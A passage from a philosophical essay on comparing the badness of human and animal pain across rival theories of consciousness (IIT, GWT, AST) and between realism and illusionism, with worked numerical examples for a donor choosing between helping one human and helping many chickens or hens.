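then u1(x) − u1(y) = u2(x) − u2(y). In other words, if the theories agree on how large one difference in value is relative to another, we should treat the differences themselves as equal.

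This rule gives contradictory answers when applied to the donor's choice. Suppose that on both theory A and theory B, a broken leg is ten times as bad as a bruise, whether the victim is a human or a chicken. If we apply the rule to the human's injuries, a broken leg is equally bad for the human on both theories, and k is 1. If we apply it to the chicken's injuries, a broken leg is equally bad for the chicken on both, and k is 20. With equal credences, sparing a hundred chickens is worth 5.25 times as much as sparing the human in the first case and about 0.95 times as much in the second. Tarsney reports that MacAskill raised this kind of inconsistency as an objection, and that Sepielli abandoned the proposal because of it.

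The same conflict can arise for theories that value the same things. Reducing Suffering describes Jim, who has a fairly painless childhood and dies of cancer at 23 after months of suffering. A traditional utilitarian might value his happiness at +10 and his suffering at −1. A negative utilitarian, who gives more weight to suffering, might think the suffering outweighs the happiness by ten to one. If both value the happiness at +10, the negative utilitarian values the suffering at −100, and with equal credence in each view, Jim's life has an expected value of −40.5. If both value the suffering at −1, the negative utilitarian values the happiness at +0.1, and the expected value is +4.05.

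Tarsney would look at why the theories disagree. His example is Simone, who is undecided between utilitarianism and a theory that gives people below some level of wellbeing twice the weight of people above it. If the second theory does this because deprivation is bad beyond the suffering it causes, then badly off people count for more than they do on utilitarianism. If it does this because well-off people can't demand as much from others, then well-off people count for less. Even if the theory offers no explanation, Simone can assume that badly off people's interests count for between one and two times as much as they do on utilitarianism. Tarsney calls this rough comparability.

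The donor could likewise limit k to a range, from 1, which holds the human's pain constant, to 20, which holds the chicken's pain constant. Helping the human is then better when fewer than 20 chickens are at stake, and helping the chickens is better when more than 105 are. This range settles many cases that would otherwise stay open, but not the donor's choice between one human and a hundred chickens.

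### Comparisons that don't rely on overlap

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* also describes a proposal that Carr made in 2020, which avoids comparing theories altogether. The donor forms credences about how much value each option really has, whatever the correct moral view turns out to be. If cr(u(a) = λ) is the credence that option a has value λ, the option's expected value is

E(a) = Σ cr(u(a) = λ) × λ.

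Someone bidding for an old painting can estimate its resale price in this way without listing every theory about who painted it. But the possible values must already be on one scale. A donor who thinks that helping the human is equally likely to be worth 1 or 20 has already judged that twenty times as much may be at stake in one case as in the other, and the formula can't justify that judgement.

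Constructivists about intertheoretic comparisons think that no exchange rate exists independently of the people who are uncertain. On one constructivist account, a comparison is correct if it would result from ideal deliberation about what to do, guided by norms of simplicity, conservatism and coherence. Simplicity would favour a k of 1 over a k of 17.3 unless there were a special reason for the latter. Conservatism would favour keeping existing judgements, so a donor who starts to take chickens seriously would have some reason not to revise how bad they think human pain is. Coherence would rule out using a k of 1 for choices about chickens and 20 for choices about pigs, because both convert between the same two theories.

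This answers the rescaling argument without requiring a prior fact about which multiple is right. It could also resolve conflicts between overlaps, if the norms favour one of them. But conservatism makes the result depend on where someone starts. A farmer who has spent years around hens might be surer how bad a hen's distress is than how bad a stranger's pain is, and so might hold the hen's distress constant. For Thomas, conservatism alone gives no clear answer, because he can keep his old estimate of human welfare or of animal welfare, but not both. Constructivists can accept that careful people may reach different exchange rates, but this is harder for someone who thinks there is a fact about how much a hen suffers.

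## Can the experiences that the theories set out to explain supply a common unit?

A donor who holds a human's pain constant across theories will use different exchange rates from a farmer who holds a hen's distress constant. MichaelStJules argued that the donor has the better reason for choosing a human's pain. People feel pain before they have any theory of it, and researchers developed theories of consciousness such as IIT, GWT and AST to explain what people feel rather than the distress of hens.

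### The argument from common facts

His argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. People value their experiences directly, whatever produces them.
2. How bad a pain seems to the person who has it does not depend on which theory of consciousness is true.
3. Rival theories of consciousness are attempts to explain that same pain.
4. We can therefore hold the value of the pain constant across the theories.
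5. Uncertainty between the theories is therefore uncertainty about other beings, and about how far they have anything like that pain.

Muehlhauser's example of a twisted ankle illustrates the first premise. In a version set during a soccer game, he feels the rush of pain and hopes that nothing like it, whatever it is, happens to fish. He then considers what his nervous system was doing before he noticed the injury, and isn't sure he would care if that were all that happened in an injured fish. He makes both judgements without knowing what the pain consists of.

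Some participants in the debate over moral weights support the second premise with the example of a pricked finger, which hurts the same amount no matter how the number of neurons in a person's cortex turns out to affect their capacity to suffer. Similarly, someone with a migraine should feel no better or worse after learning how human suffering compares with a chicken's.

The discovery that ice is water shows how the conclusions are supposed to follow. Suppose someone thinks water is good in itself. They have 100 kg of liquid water and 900 kg of ice, but don't yet know whether ice is a form of water or a different substance. Learning that ice is water would be good news, because they would have 1,000 kg of water rather than 100 kg. The discovery adds the ice to the total, but the liquid water still weighs 100 kg. Similarly, someone who learns that hens feel pain learns that there is more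 pain in the world than they thought, but that person's own pains are as bad as before.

### Testing the premises

The first premise seems true of most people. People don't generally think a headache matters less because humans turned out to have about 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion, though someone who valued neurons for their own sake might. But a person who thinks pain matters because it happens to an immaterial soul may care less about pain if they become a materialist, and the argument gives them no reason to hold its value constant.

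The conversion factor, k, compares the same pain under two theories, so it doesn't matter to the second premise whether believing a theory can change which pains a person has. Someone who becomes convinced of GWT might make a habit of thinking about other things when hurt, and so feel their injuries less, but they would then have a different, milder pain.

There is also a gap between how bad a pain seems and how bad it is. Hedonists can close it easily, because they measure welfare by how good or bad experiences feel. Someone who thinks a pain can be much worse for a person than it ever seems to them would need a further argument.

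A more serious objection is that some theories appear to imply different amounts of pain for the same person. Humans might seem to suffer far more if the intensity of pain rises with the square of the number of neurons than if it rises in proportion to that number. This comparison confuses two questions. The first is how much a pricked finger would hurt if the laws connecting neurons to pain were different from the actual laws, and the answer might be "far more". The second is how much it hurts if the squared law turns out to be the actual one. In that case, the law already held every time the donor pricked a finger, so the answer is "as much as it always has". The donor needs the answer to the second question because they are unsure which law is actual.

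The two laws also leave the absolute amount of pain open. If n is the number of neurons, intensity is a × n under the proportional law and b × n² under the squared law, but neither law determines its constant. Newton's law of gravity likewise describes how the pull between two bodies depends on their masses and distance, but physicists had to measure its constant. If the donor chooses a and b so that both laws give the right intensity for a human's pricked finger, the laws still give different intensities for rats.

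If we assume that a single neuron produces the same intensity under both laws, k is 86 billion, but we have then chosen a and b to fit something nobody has ever felt. If a theory came with its own constant and implied that a pricked finger is agony, the mild pain of a real pinprick would be evidence against the theory. The donor should then lower their credence in it instead of raising k.

The hen's pain also feels the way it does whichever theory is true, but the donor can't hold both pains constant, because the theories disagree about the ratio between them. The donor has felt a human's pain but never a hen's, so they treat the human's pain as the known amount and let the hen's vary. The donor with two charities handled an uncertain ratio in the same way. This approach depends on the donor understanding their own pains well, which critics have also challenged.

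### Two ways of valuing consciousness

A person can value consciousness, whatever it turns out to be, or value the property that a particular theory identifies with it. The difference becomes apparent only when the person changes their mind about the theory.

Suppose Priya cares about pain, whatever it is, and Tom cares about broadcasts of injuries in a global workspace. Both accept GWT, so they agree about which animals to help. Then both come to accept IIT instead. Priya concludes that what she always cared about is a cause–effect structure. She thinks she was wrong about what her pains are, but she has no reason to think they were better or worse than she took them to be.

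By contrast, if broadcasts are what Tom values, he should go on valuing them even if IIT is true, because brains would still broadcast injuries. He should even care about a computer that broadcasts reports of damage through a workspace, although according to IIT it may feel almost nothing. He could instead stop valuing broadcasts and start valuing cause–effect structures, but this would be a new value, and his old one wouldn't determine how strong it should be.

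The argument from common facts works for Priya because the first premise is true of her. It fails for Tom because he has only ever valued his pain as a broadcast. If he were undecided between valuing broadcasts and valuing structures, he would have two utility functions and no obvious exchange rate between them, as in Tomasik's elephant case.

Most donors are probably more like Priya. Muehlhauser avoids defining consciousness as the set of mental processes he cares about, because this would mix a scientific explanation with a moral judgement. He also expects the concept to change as scientists learn more. Biologists kept the concept of life when they found no vital force, and now identify life with features such as metabolism and reproduction. People who valued life, whatever it turned out to be, could go on valuing it, but anyone who valued the vital force itself had to conclude that nothing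 had ever had that value.

The same could happen to a person who values phenomenal properties as such, if illusionists are right that there are none. Holding the value of pain constant between realism and illusionism is therefore harder to justify than holding it constant between two theories that realists accept.

### How rival theories can describe one pain

Priya's attitude makes sense only if proponents of IIT and GWT mean the same thing by "pain". On one traditional view of language, a word refers to whatever fits the descriptions that speakers associate with it. If one speaker then uses "pain" to mean a certain cause–effect structure and another uses it to mean a certain broadcast, they are talking about different things rather than disagreeing. Raatikainen (2007) explains in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science* how a version of this view led some philosophers to conclude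 that there is no neutral language for comparing rival scientific theories.

The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed an alternative in which what a word refers to depends largely on samples. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he abbreviates as XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Even so, Putnam argues, the person on Earth was referring to H₂O and the double to XYZ.

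People can introduce the word "water" by pointing to a glass and calling the liquid in it water. The word then applies to anything that is the same liquid. Finding out what counts as the same liquid may take a lot of scientific work, but speakers can use the word before anyone has done it. Two people in 1750 who pointed to the same glass could therefore have disagreed about whether water was an element or a compound while talking about the same substance, and only one of them would have been right.

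Later speakers don't need to see the sample. In Raatikainen's summary of Kripke's account, someone first introduces a name by pointing or by giving a description, and others learn it from earlier speakers. They can use the name successfully while believing many false things about what it names.

"Pain" could work the same way. Proponents of IIT and GWT can each prick a finger and say they want to explain this, and whatever else is like it. At most one of them is right about what it is. Muehlhauser adopts a similar definition by example, which gives dreams and vivid emotions as examples of consciousness and the release of growth hormone as an example of something that isn't conscious.

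Defining a word by pointing at an example can fail. If someone defines "water" by pointing at a glass that turns out to contain gin, Putnam says, they don't intend the definition to stand, and some fallback condition applies. By analogy, "consciousness" might need a new definition if dreams, emotions and pains turned out to have nothing important in common.

A term introduced only by description is more likely to refer to nothing. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, but nobody introduced the word by pointing to a sample of it. Raatikainen suggests that the word meant roughly "the substance emitted in combustion", and since there is no such substance, it referred to nothing. He compares it to "Jack the Ripper", understood as whoever committed a certain series of murders. If a different person had committed each one, there would have been no Jack the Ripper. A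 researcher who introduces "pain" as the name of a state with some special, non-physical property takes the same risk. Introducing the word with the example of a pricked finger avoids it, because the finger hurts whether or not the property exists.

### Where reference becomes unclear

The history of chemistry is more complicated than the ice example suggests. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn points out that "H₂O" applies to ice and steam as well as liquid water, whereas in 1750 "water" applied only to the liquid. Chemists then classified substances largely by whether they were solid, liquid or gas, and considered liquidity essential to water. They reorganised the whole classification in the 1780s. A modern chemist has to specify "liquid H₂O" to refer to what chemists in 1750 called water.

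Chemistry therefore can't settle how much the person with 900 kg of ice has of what they valued. They still have only 100 kg if it had to be liquid, but 1,000 kg if they valued the substance in any form. A donor could have the same difficulty with a hen whose state resembles human pain in some ways and differs in others. But the samples, the 100 kg of liquid and the human's pain, count however the ice and the hen's state are classified.

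A related difficulty is that every sample belongs to many kinds. Raatikainen's example is a tiger, which is also a feline and a mammal, and may be a Siberian tiger. Pointing at the animal doesn't show which of these kinds a new word is supposed to name. Philosophers who accept Kripke's account have long replied that the speaker must also have some general category in mind, such as "animal". Pointing at a pain has the same limitation, because the pain is both a "human pain" and a "vertebrate pain". The kind the donor has in mind affects whether a hen's state counts, but not how much the pricked finger hurts.

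Kuhn draws a more radical conclusion from cases like water. He thinks successive scientific theories can be incommensurable, meaning that no common language can fully express both. On his view, a person can learn both theories' languages but can't always translate one into the other. He borrowed the word "incommensurable" from mathematics, where it means "having no common measure". The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, goes into both a whole number of times. Yet the diagonal is √2 times as long as the side, so lengths that are incommensurable in this mathematical sense can still be compared.

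Theories of consciousness can be compared without fully translating one into another. As Raatikainen argues, it is enough that some words keep their reference when the theory changes. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* defends the moderate position that the reference of words such as "water" can change, but that nobody has conclusively shown that a change of theory changes it. Even Kuhn accepts that the everyday word "water", as opposed to the chemist's term, has kept much the same reference throughout history, and "pain" is mainly an everyday word.

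The philosopher Hartry Field described another way reference can be unclear in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). In Newton's physics, a body has one mass. Einstein's theory allows for two quantities, a proper mass that is the same at every speed and a relativistic mass that increases with speed. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field argued that Newtonians who spoke of mass did not determinately refer to either quantity, but partially referred to both.

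The two masses are related by

relativistic mass = proper mass / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. A one-kilogram weight at rest has a mass of exactly 1 kg in both senses, so physicists can use it to define a unit without deciding which one Newton meant. If the weight travels at 60% of the speed of light, its proper mass is still 1 kg but its relativistic mass is 1.25 kg. Newton's word then gives no definite answer.

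If Papineau is right about our concept of pain, "pain" might be similarly indeterminate between an integrated structure and a broadcast. The donor could still use a human's pain as the unit, as physicists use the weight at rest. The indeterminacy would appear only when the donor considered a hen with a different mixture of the two.

The comparison is limited because the formula guarantees that the two masses are equal at rest, whereas the claim that IIT and GWT assign equal value to the human's pain depends on the third premise. If the theories set out to explain different things, the donor has no guarantee that the two values are equal.

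### One broken leg under three theories

If the premises hold, the donor has a second shared point besides zero, which the earlier attempts at conversion lacked. The human's broken leg is then the same pain whether theory A or theory B is true, so k is 1, and with equal credences the donor should spare the hundred chickens.

The same method works for three theories. Suppose the donor has added a theory of valence to each of IIT, GWT and AST, and has somehow measured the pain of a broken leg in a human and in a hen. The numbers in the table are invented.

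| | IIT | GWT | AST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's pain, in the theory's own unit | 50 | 200 | 10 |
| Hen's pain, in the theory's own unit | 5 | 80 | 0 |
| Human's pain, in the common unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hen's pain, in the common unit | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Donor's credence in the theory | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The common unit is the human's broken leg, so the donor divides each column by the human's number. The hen's expected pain is

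0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.22.

Sparing five hens is therefore slightly better than sparing one human, and sparing a hundred is 22 times as good.

The result doesn't depend on how each theory's proponents set up their scale, because dividing by the human's number cancels any change like the one in Tomasik's rescaling argument.

The calculation also shows that the donor's uncertainty affects only the value given to the hen's pain. That value rises from 0.22 to 0.4 if the donor becomes certain of GWT, and falls to 0 if they become certain of AST. The value for the human's pain is 1 throughout.

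Even a small credence that chickens feel pain intensely has a large effect on comparisons made in this unit. MichaelStJules suggests at least a 5% chance that a similar bone break would hurt a chicken about as intensely as it would a human. If so, the chicken's expected pain is at least 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, even if it feels nothing in every other case. Sparing a hundred chickens such a break would then be at least five times as good as sparing one human. Someone who thinks 5% is far too high can still accept the unit.

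### What the unit leaves open

The donor still needs the hen's numbers, which the argument doesn't include. The 5, 80 and 0 are placeholders for unknown facts about a hen's cause–effect structure, workspace and model of attention.

Even after measuring the hen's brain, the donor would need to know how pain depends on the quantity measured, as with neuron counts. The hen has a tenth of the human's quantity under IIT, so her pain is 0.1 if the two are proportional, 0.01 if pain rises with the square of the quantity, and about 0.32 if it rises with the square root. If pain depends on the quantity relative to the animal's own maximum, hers could be 1.

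All four possibilities fit the two shared points, which are that a being with none of the quantity has no pain and that the human's pain is 1. The common unit lets the donor assign a credence to each possibility and average the results, but it does not provide evidence for any of them.

The argument also gives a k of 1 only for the experience the donor chooses as the unit. Suppose that a severe burn is twice as bad as a broken leg if IIT is true and three times as bad if GWT is true. If the broken leg is worth 1 under both theories, the burn is worth 2 under IIT and 3 under GWT, so k is 1.5 for the burn. But someone who has had both injuries could make the same argument about the burn, that it hurt as much as it did whichever theory is true.

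## Do the three theories set out to explain the same thing?

A human's pain can serve as a common unit only if the rival theories are all attempts to explain that pain. The proponents of IIT, GWT and AST may have different aims, like two researchers studying the same folk remedy, one to learn how it cures people and the other to learn why people say it cured them. The second researcher could succeed even if the remedy never cured anyone, so the two would be studying different things even if they interviewed the same patients.

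### What the proponents want to explain

In Mudrik and colleagues' paper on a 2022 public debate, proponents of five theories state what they want to explain. Melanie Boly, who represents IIT, wants to explain why consciousness is present or absent, and why particular experiences feel the way they do. The first question includes why people lose consciousness in a generalised seizure, when their neurons fire as much as they can. The second includes how a broken leg feels, which IIT's proponents intend to explain but have not yet done so. They began with the experience of space because people can examine its structure by introspection more easily than that of colour or pain.

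Dehaene also wants GWT to explain both the processes that require consciousness and what a person experiences at a given moment. The second includes any experience that people can report. He regards reports as evidence of experience rather than as the thing he wants to explain. But he writes that "what we experience as consciousness is the availability of information". If that is literally true, explaining how information becomes available leaves no further feeling to explain.

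AST sets out to explain something different, namely how a brain comes to claim that it has a subjective experience. In *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, Graziano (2019) writes that the theory "does not explain how a brain generates a subjective experience". He had described the theory's aim the same way in *Consciousness Engineered* (2016).

Graziano uses "claim" to mean more than a spoken sentence. A girl who crawls about barking may say that she is a puppy, but her brain also contains the information that she has hands and ate breakfast with a spoon. If someone could rewrite all that information, including her memories and her brain's model of her body, she would sincerely believe she was a puppy. Graziano thinks our conviction that we are conscious is like this belief, because it comes from a model that the brain builds automatically and we can't change by thinking. *Towards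 full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) likewise says that, according to AST, the contents of this model are the information behind our judgements of awareness.

### How far the proponents agree

The proponents in the 2022 debate, who represented IIT, GWT and other theories but not AST, agreed that they all want to explain phenomenology, meaning what experiences are like. Mudrik and colleagues found this surprising because earlier writers had suspected that the theories were meant to explain different things.

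The participants disagreed, however, about what phenomenology includes. When people concentrate on one thing, they often fail to notice something else in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Dehaene thinks people process the unnoticed object unconsciously. Boly thinks they may experience some of its simple features without recognising what it is. Lamme thinks they fully experience it but can't report it. The participants could not agree on a test to settle the matter, and Lamme compared their differences to differences in taste.

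Experiments on the theories also tend to study different aspects of consciousness. In a database of 503 experiments, 81% of those on IIT concern states of consciousness, such as being awake or asleep, whereas 72% of those on GWT concern what people are conscious of. Researchers working on the two theories could still be trying to explain the same thing, even if most of their evidence is about different parts of it.

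In *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness*, the philosopher Dylan Ludwig (2025) argues more optimistically that the target "seems undisputed", because everyone wants to understand the fact that there is something it is like to be us, which researchers can pick out without a detailed definition. But he also argues that no single theory will cover every conscious being, because each theory probably describes features that only some experiences have. If he is right on both points, the donor can still use a human's pain as the unit but has no theory that is sure to apply to a hen.

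The theorists who disagree about unnoticed objects could also disagree about the seconds before someone notices a twisted ankle. Once the person notices the injury and complains about it, everyone in the debate would count the pain as conscious. The donor should therefore use as the unit a pain that the person notices and can report.

### Realism and illusionism

AST's target raises a larger problem, because realists and illusionists disagree about what a theory of consciousness has to explain. Realists think experiences have phenomenal properties, such as the felt awfulness of a pain, and that a theory has to explain these properties. Illusionists think experiences only seem to have them, and that a theory has to explain why they seem to. Illusionists accept that broken legs hurt, but deny that the hurting involves a private quality that nobody could describe in physical terms.

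Weak illusionists accept that phenomenal properties exist but think introspection misleads us about some of their features, while strong illusionists deny that these properties exist. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, argues that any plausible theory on which consciousness is physical must be at least weakly illusionist. He adds that on some views, including Graziano's, weak and strong illusionism differ only in wording.

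IIT is a realist theory, since its proponents start from the existence of experience and try to account for all its properties. GWT is harder to classify. Dehaene is a functionalist: he thinks consciousness depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. A functionalist can be a realist who identifies the feeling of pain with a broadcast, or an illusionist who accepts the broadcast but denies that pain has a private quality. Dehaene's stated target fits the realist reading, but his remark about availability could fit either.

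AST is usually classed as illusionist. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a survey of theories, describes it that way, and Closer To Truth's *Graziano’s Attention Schema Theory* lists it under "Eliminative/Illusionism". The survey also raises the objection that AST may explain why we talk about consciousness without explaining what an experience feels like. Supporters of AST reply that the brain's model misleads us about what an experience feels like.

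Graziano has had reservations about calling AST illusionist. In his 2019 paper he says that the label could apply but may not fit perfectly, because illusionists seem to ask how the brain generates an illusion of experience, whereas he asks how it makes claims. Elsewhere he called AST a kind of illusionism but said that admitting this was "the kiss of death for a theory". The psychologist Susan Blackmore quotes that remark in *But AST really is illusionism* and argues that he and his colleagues would have made their position clearer by using the label from the start.

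By 2024, Graziano's main objection was to the word "illusion". In *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024), he calls AST overtly illusionist but prefers the word "caricature", because many people take "illusion" to mean that nothing is there. He compares consciousness to a photograph of a house, photocopied until it is a blur. The house exists, but it isn't three inches tall with smudged walls. In AST, the house corresponds to attention.

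Graziano supports illusionism with an argument about causes. A person can say they are in pain only if their brain contains the information that they are in pain. If a feeling were something extra that brain activity produced, it would have to affect neurons to create that information, and nobody has found a mechanism for this. Having the feeling would not be enough to report it. Every brain has a pattern of blood flow, but people can't report theirs by introspection because that information doesn't reach the processes that produce reports.

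The argument is harder to apply to IIT than Graziano suggests. He counts IIT among the theories that leave this gap, but IIT's proponents can reply that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects, so it isn't something extra that the brain produces.

### Would equal badness be a coincidence?

In *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019), François Kammerer argues that illusionism creates a difficulty for ethics. He starts from the intuition that experiences can make a situation good or bad. Pain, for example, seems bad because it feels awful. Illusionists don't believe in phenomenal properties, so those who think that value depends on these properties may have to give up many ordinary moral judgements. Illusionists who deny that value depends on them need another explanation of why pain is bad.

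Suppose pain would be bad because of its phenomenal properties, if it had any. If illusionism is true, it has none, but it might still be bad for another reason, perhaps because people want so strongly for it to stop. Kammerer argues that it would be an amazing coincidence if this other reason made pain exactly as bad as the phenomenal properties would have. Similarly, a collector might value a painting at a million dollars because they think Vermeer painted it. If it turns out to be a forgery, the collector may still value its beauty, but it would be strange if they valued the beauty alone at exactly a million dollars.

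As before, h1 is how bad the human's broken leg is if realism is true, h2 is how bad it is if illusionism is true, and the conversion factor k is h2/h1. Kammerer's argument shows that someone who values pain's phenomenal properties has no reason to set k to exactly 1, but it doesn't show that k is small.

Muehlhauser gives the most direct reply. He assumes illusionism throughout his report and still thinks pain is bad. He says his intuitions about pain were about the rush of pain from his ankle, whatever it consisted of, and never depended on the features that illusionists consider illusory.

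For someone with this attitude, the match between h1 and h2 isn't a coincidence, because the attitude determines both. The philosopher Adam Pautz makes a related point about a different coincidence in his comments on David Chalmers's work. He argues that a match between two things isn't lucky just because they could have failed to match.

Muehlhauser's reply depends partly on his view of ethics. He thinks moral judgements are about what he would value if he were better informed, rather than about objective moral facts, so his own attitude to pain can settle how much it matters to him. Someone who believes in objective moral facts might have the same attitude and still worry that pain is bad only because of its phenomenal properties. The reply also doesn't apply to people who find, on reflection, that they value those properties for their own sake.

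### Looking for a neutral target

Realists and illusionists could still share a unit if they agreed on a description of what they both want to explain. Keith Frankish, a philosopher who defends illusionism, proposed such a description in 2012. He uses "zero qualia" to mean whichever properties of our experiences lead us to judge that they have private, indescribable qualities. These properties may turn out to be phenomenal if realism is true, while if illusionism is true they are "quasi-phenomenal", meaning physical properties that introspection misrepresents as phenomenal. A human with a broken leg has these properties either way, so the donor could hold the value of the properties constant.

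A realist may not care about zero qualia as such. Philosophers imagine zombies, beings that are physically identical to us but have no phenomenal properties. A zombie with a broken leg would scream and sincerely judge that the pain was unbearable. It would have zero qualia, since something in it leads to that judgement, but a realist who values feelings would say that nothing bad was happening to it. Realists can therefore accept Frankish's description of what everyone wants to explain and still deny that it describes what matters.

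Illusionists must also choose whether to locate the badness of pain in the physical properties that introspection misrepresents or in the misrepresentation itself. An animal could have the first without the second if its brain processed an injury much as ours does but formed no judgement about how the injury feels. So illusionists may not share a unit of welfare, even though they agree that there are no qualia.

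Chalmers's work suggests another neutral target, the meta-problem. His hard problem of consciousness is to explain why physical processes come with experience at all. The meta-problem, which he described in 2018, is to explain why we think there is a hard problem. Realists and illusionists both need an answer, because people on both sides say that experience is hard to explain. Graziano presents AST as a solution to the meta-problem, although he reports that Chalmers was unsure whether awareness, in AST, is the brain's model or whatever the model describes. Graziano replies that AST isn't designed to answer that question.

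AST may not solve the meta-problem either. Kammerer points out that the brain's model merely leaves out the physical details of attention. That might explain why people don't know what consciousness weighs, but not why they are so sure that it has no weight. Graziano compares their certainty to how we think about a tap on the shoulder. Our sense of touch contains no information about taste, yet we consider the tap's taste irrelevant rather than unknown. He thinks we regard physical properties as irrelevant to consciousness for the same reason.

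A full solution to the meta-problem would explain why a person with a broken leg judges that the pain is awful, but the donor would still need to know whether that judgement is correct. For a realist, the judgement is evidence of the pain, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. Two doctors can agree on the reading but disagree about whether the patient has a fever if one of them suspects that the thermometer is broken.

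MichaelStJules sees this problem and is much less convinced by his argument when it applies to realism and illusionism. In his view, each treats as fundamental what the other treats as a measure or a consequence. Realists think judgements about pain matter only as signs of the feeling, whereas illusionists treat the judgements, or the properties that cause them, as central. He still thinks it is reasonable to value consciousness, whatever it turns out to be. But he is more confident about comparing realist theories with one another, or illusionist theories with one another, than about comparing realist theories with illusionist ones. His example of IIT, GWT and AST includes both kinds of theory, so the argument doesn't support all three comparisons equally.

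### IIT and GWT

On the realist reading of GWT, this pair has the most common ground, because Boly and Dehaene both want to explain what experiences are like. If a person notices a broken leg and complains about it, both would say that the person feels pain and that their theory should eventually explain how that pain feels. A donor who cares about that feeling has good reason to set k to 1.

The comparison has a small drawback. Dehaene thinks experience is sparse and consists of what a person can access, while IIT allows for experience that a person can never report. According to IIT, a person with a broken leg might therefore feel more than they could ever describe. To keep the unit the same across the theories, the donor has to use the pain the person notices and treat any further suffering as an addition under IIT.

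If GWT is read as an illusionist theory, the donor has to compare a realist theory with an illusionist one. Graziano describes such a version, in which the brain also builds a simplified model of its own workspace. The broadcast lets a person say there is an apple in front of them, and the model lets them add that they have an experience of it. Proponents of IIT and of this version of GWT can agree that a person with a broken leg judges the pain to be awful, but they disagree about whether a feeling lies behind the judgement. The donor can set k to 1 only by valuing the pain, whatever it turns out to be, as Muehlhauser does.

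Making IIT illusionist would avoid this problem, but a donor who did so would be replacing the theory rather than finding a common unit for it. Graziano suggests that integrated information might be what the brain represents, inaccurately, as experience. In his version, integrated information is no longer identical to experience, and a system that has it but doesn't model it isn't conscious. Graziano himself doubts that IIT's proponents would accept the change.

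### IIT and AST

AST and IIT have the least in common. A computer that imitated a person perfectly by modeling its own attention would claim to be aware for the reasons AST gives, but according to IIT, it might feel almost nothing. A large grid of inactive logic gates would have a rich experience if IIT is true, but it would make no claims for AST to explain. Adult humans have both the experience that IIT tries to explain and the claims that AST tries to explain, but these are different things.

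Proponents of both theories can therefore agree only on the human's own reaction to the pain, which is to judge it awful and want it to stop. A donor who values the pain without assuming anything about its nature can use it as the unit. Kammerer's argument applies in full to a donor who values feelings as IIT's proponents describe them. AST might then imply that a broken leg is less bad than it seems, or that it is bad for a reason that there is no obvious way to convert into an amount of felt awfulness.

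### GWT and AST

If GWT is realist, these two theories also fall on opposite sides of the divide, but their proponents share more evidence. Both rely heavily on people's reports and give attention a central role. Blackmore discusses a distinction that Graziano and his colleagues draw between "consciousness" as the information in the workspace and "consciousness" as the mysterious, non-physical essence that people believe they have. She thinks the second is what everyone really wants to explain, and that calling the first "consciousness" encourages people to assume that everything in the workspace has phenomenal properties. On the realist reading, proponents of GWT make that assumption, whereas Graziano tries to explain why people find it natural. The donor can hold the reported pain constant between the two theories, but can't claim that both explain the same feeling.

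If GWT is illusionist, its conflict with AST largely disappears. Attention strengthens signals, and the strongest ones enter the workspace, so a brain that models its workspace is more or less modelling its attention. Graziano concludes that AST and the illusionist version of GWT are versions of one theory. Proponents of both would want to explain the same judgement, that the broken leg hurts terribly, and could trace it to the same kind of model.

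But to reach this agreement, the donor has to give up the view that pain is bad because it feels awful. Kammerer suggests that illusionists might instead appeal to what people want. A broken leg would then be bad because the person desperately wants the pain to stop, and how bad it is would depend on how strongly they want that. This gives the two theories a common unit, but someone who began as a hedonist would now be measuring the strength of desires instead of how good or bad experiences feel.

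Graziano goes further and proposes that attention, the workspace and integrated information are three partial views of one process in the cortex. If he is right, the illusionist versions of all three theories are accounts of the same thing, though he expects IIT's proponents to reject the illusionist version of their theory.

### How much depends on the divide

The earlier example of a hen's broken leg shows when this dispute would affect the donor's choice. The donor had a credence of 0.2 in IIT, 0.5 in GWT and 0.3 in AST, and the hen's pain was 0.1, 0.4 and 0 times the human's, respectively. Now let k be how bad the human's pain is under an illusionist theory, relative to a realist one. If GWT is realist, only AST is affected, and the hen's expected pain as a fraction of the human's is

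0.22 / (0.7 + 0.3k).

If GWT is illusionist, k applies to both GWT and AST, and the fraction is

(0.02 + 0.2k) / (0.2 + 0.8k).

| k | Hen's pain if GWT is realist | Hen's pain if GWT is illusionist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.25 |

The first row is for someone who thinks that pain doesn't matter at all if illusionism is true. They can ignore the illusionist theories, because nothing is at stake if they are true. On these numbers, a hundred hens still count as much as 31 or 10 humans, depending on how GWT is interpreted.

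If GWT is illusionist, a hundred hens count for between 10 and 25 humans, whatever the value of k. If GWT is realist, the human's pain outweighs that of a hundred hens only when k is above 71, which means a broken leg is more than 71 times as bad under AST as under the realist theories. Kammerer's argument allows for this but gives no reason to expect it, and most people who worry about illusionism worry that pain would matter less.

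Choices between smaller groups are more sensitive to k. With five hens and a realist GWT, the donor should help the hens if k is 1 but the human if k is above about 1.3. A donor who values phenomenal properties for their own sake has no obvious way to tell whether k is above that threshold.

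## Does our own experience fix a single unit?

If the donor considers only theories that try to explain the same felt pain, the donor can set k to 1 for a human's broken leg, provided that feeling a pain shows a person how bad it is. Shiller (2024) relies on this assumption in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* when he defends Rethink Priorities' use of human units. He thinks introspection gives people a unit of suffering that they can later recall and imagine, though he admits that this access to our own minds is "somewhat mysterious and open to doubt".

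### Could a robot know how bad a pain is?

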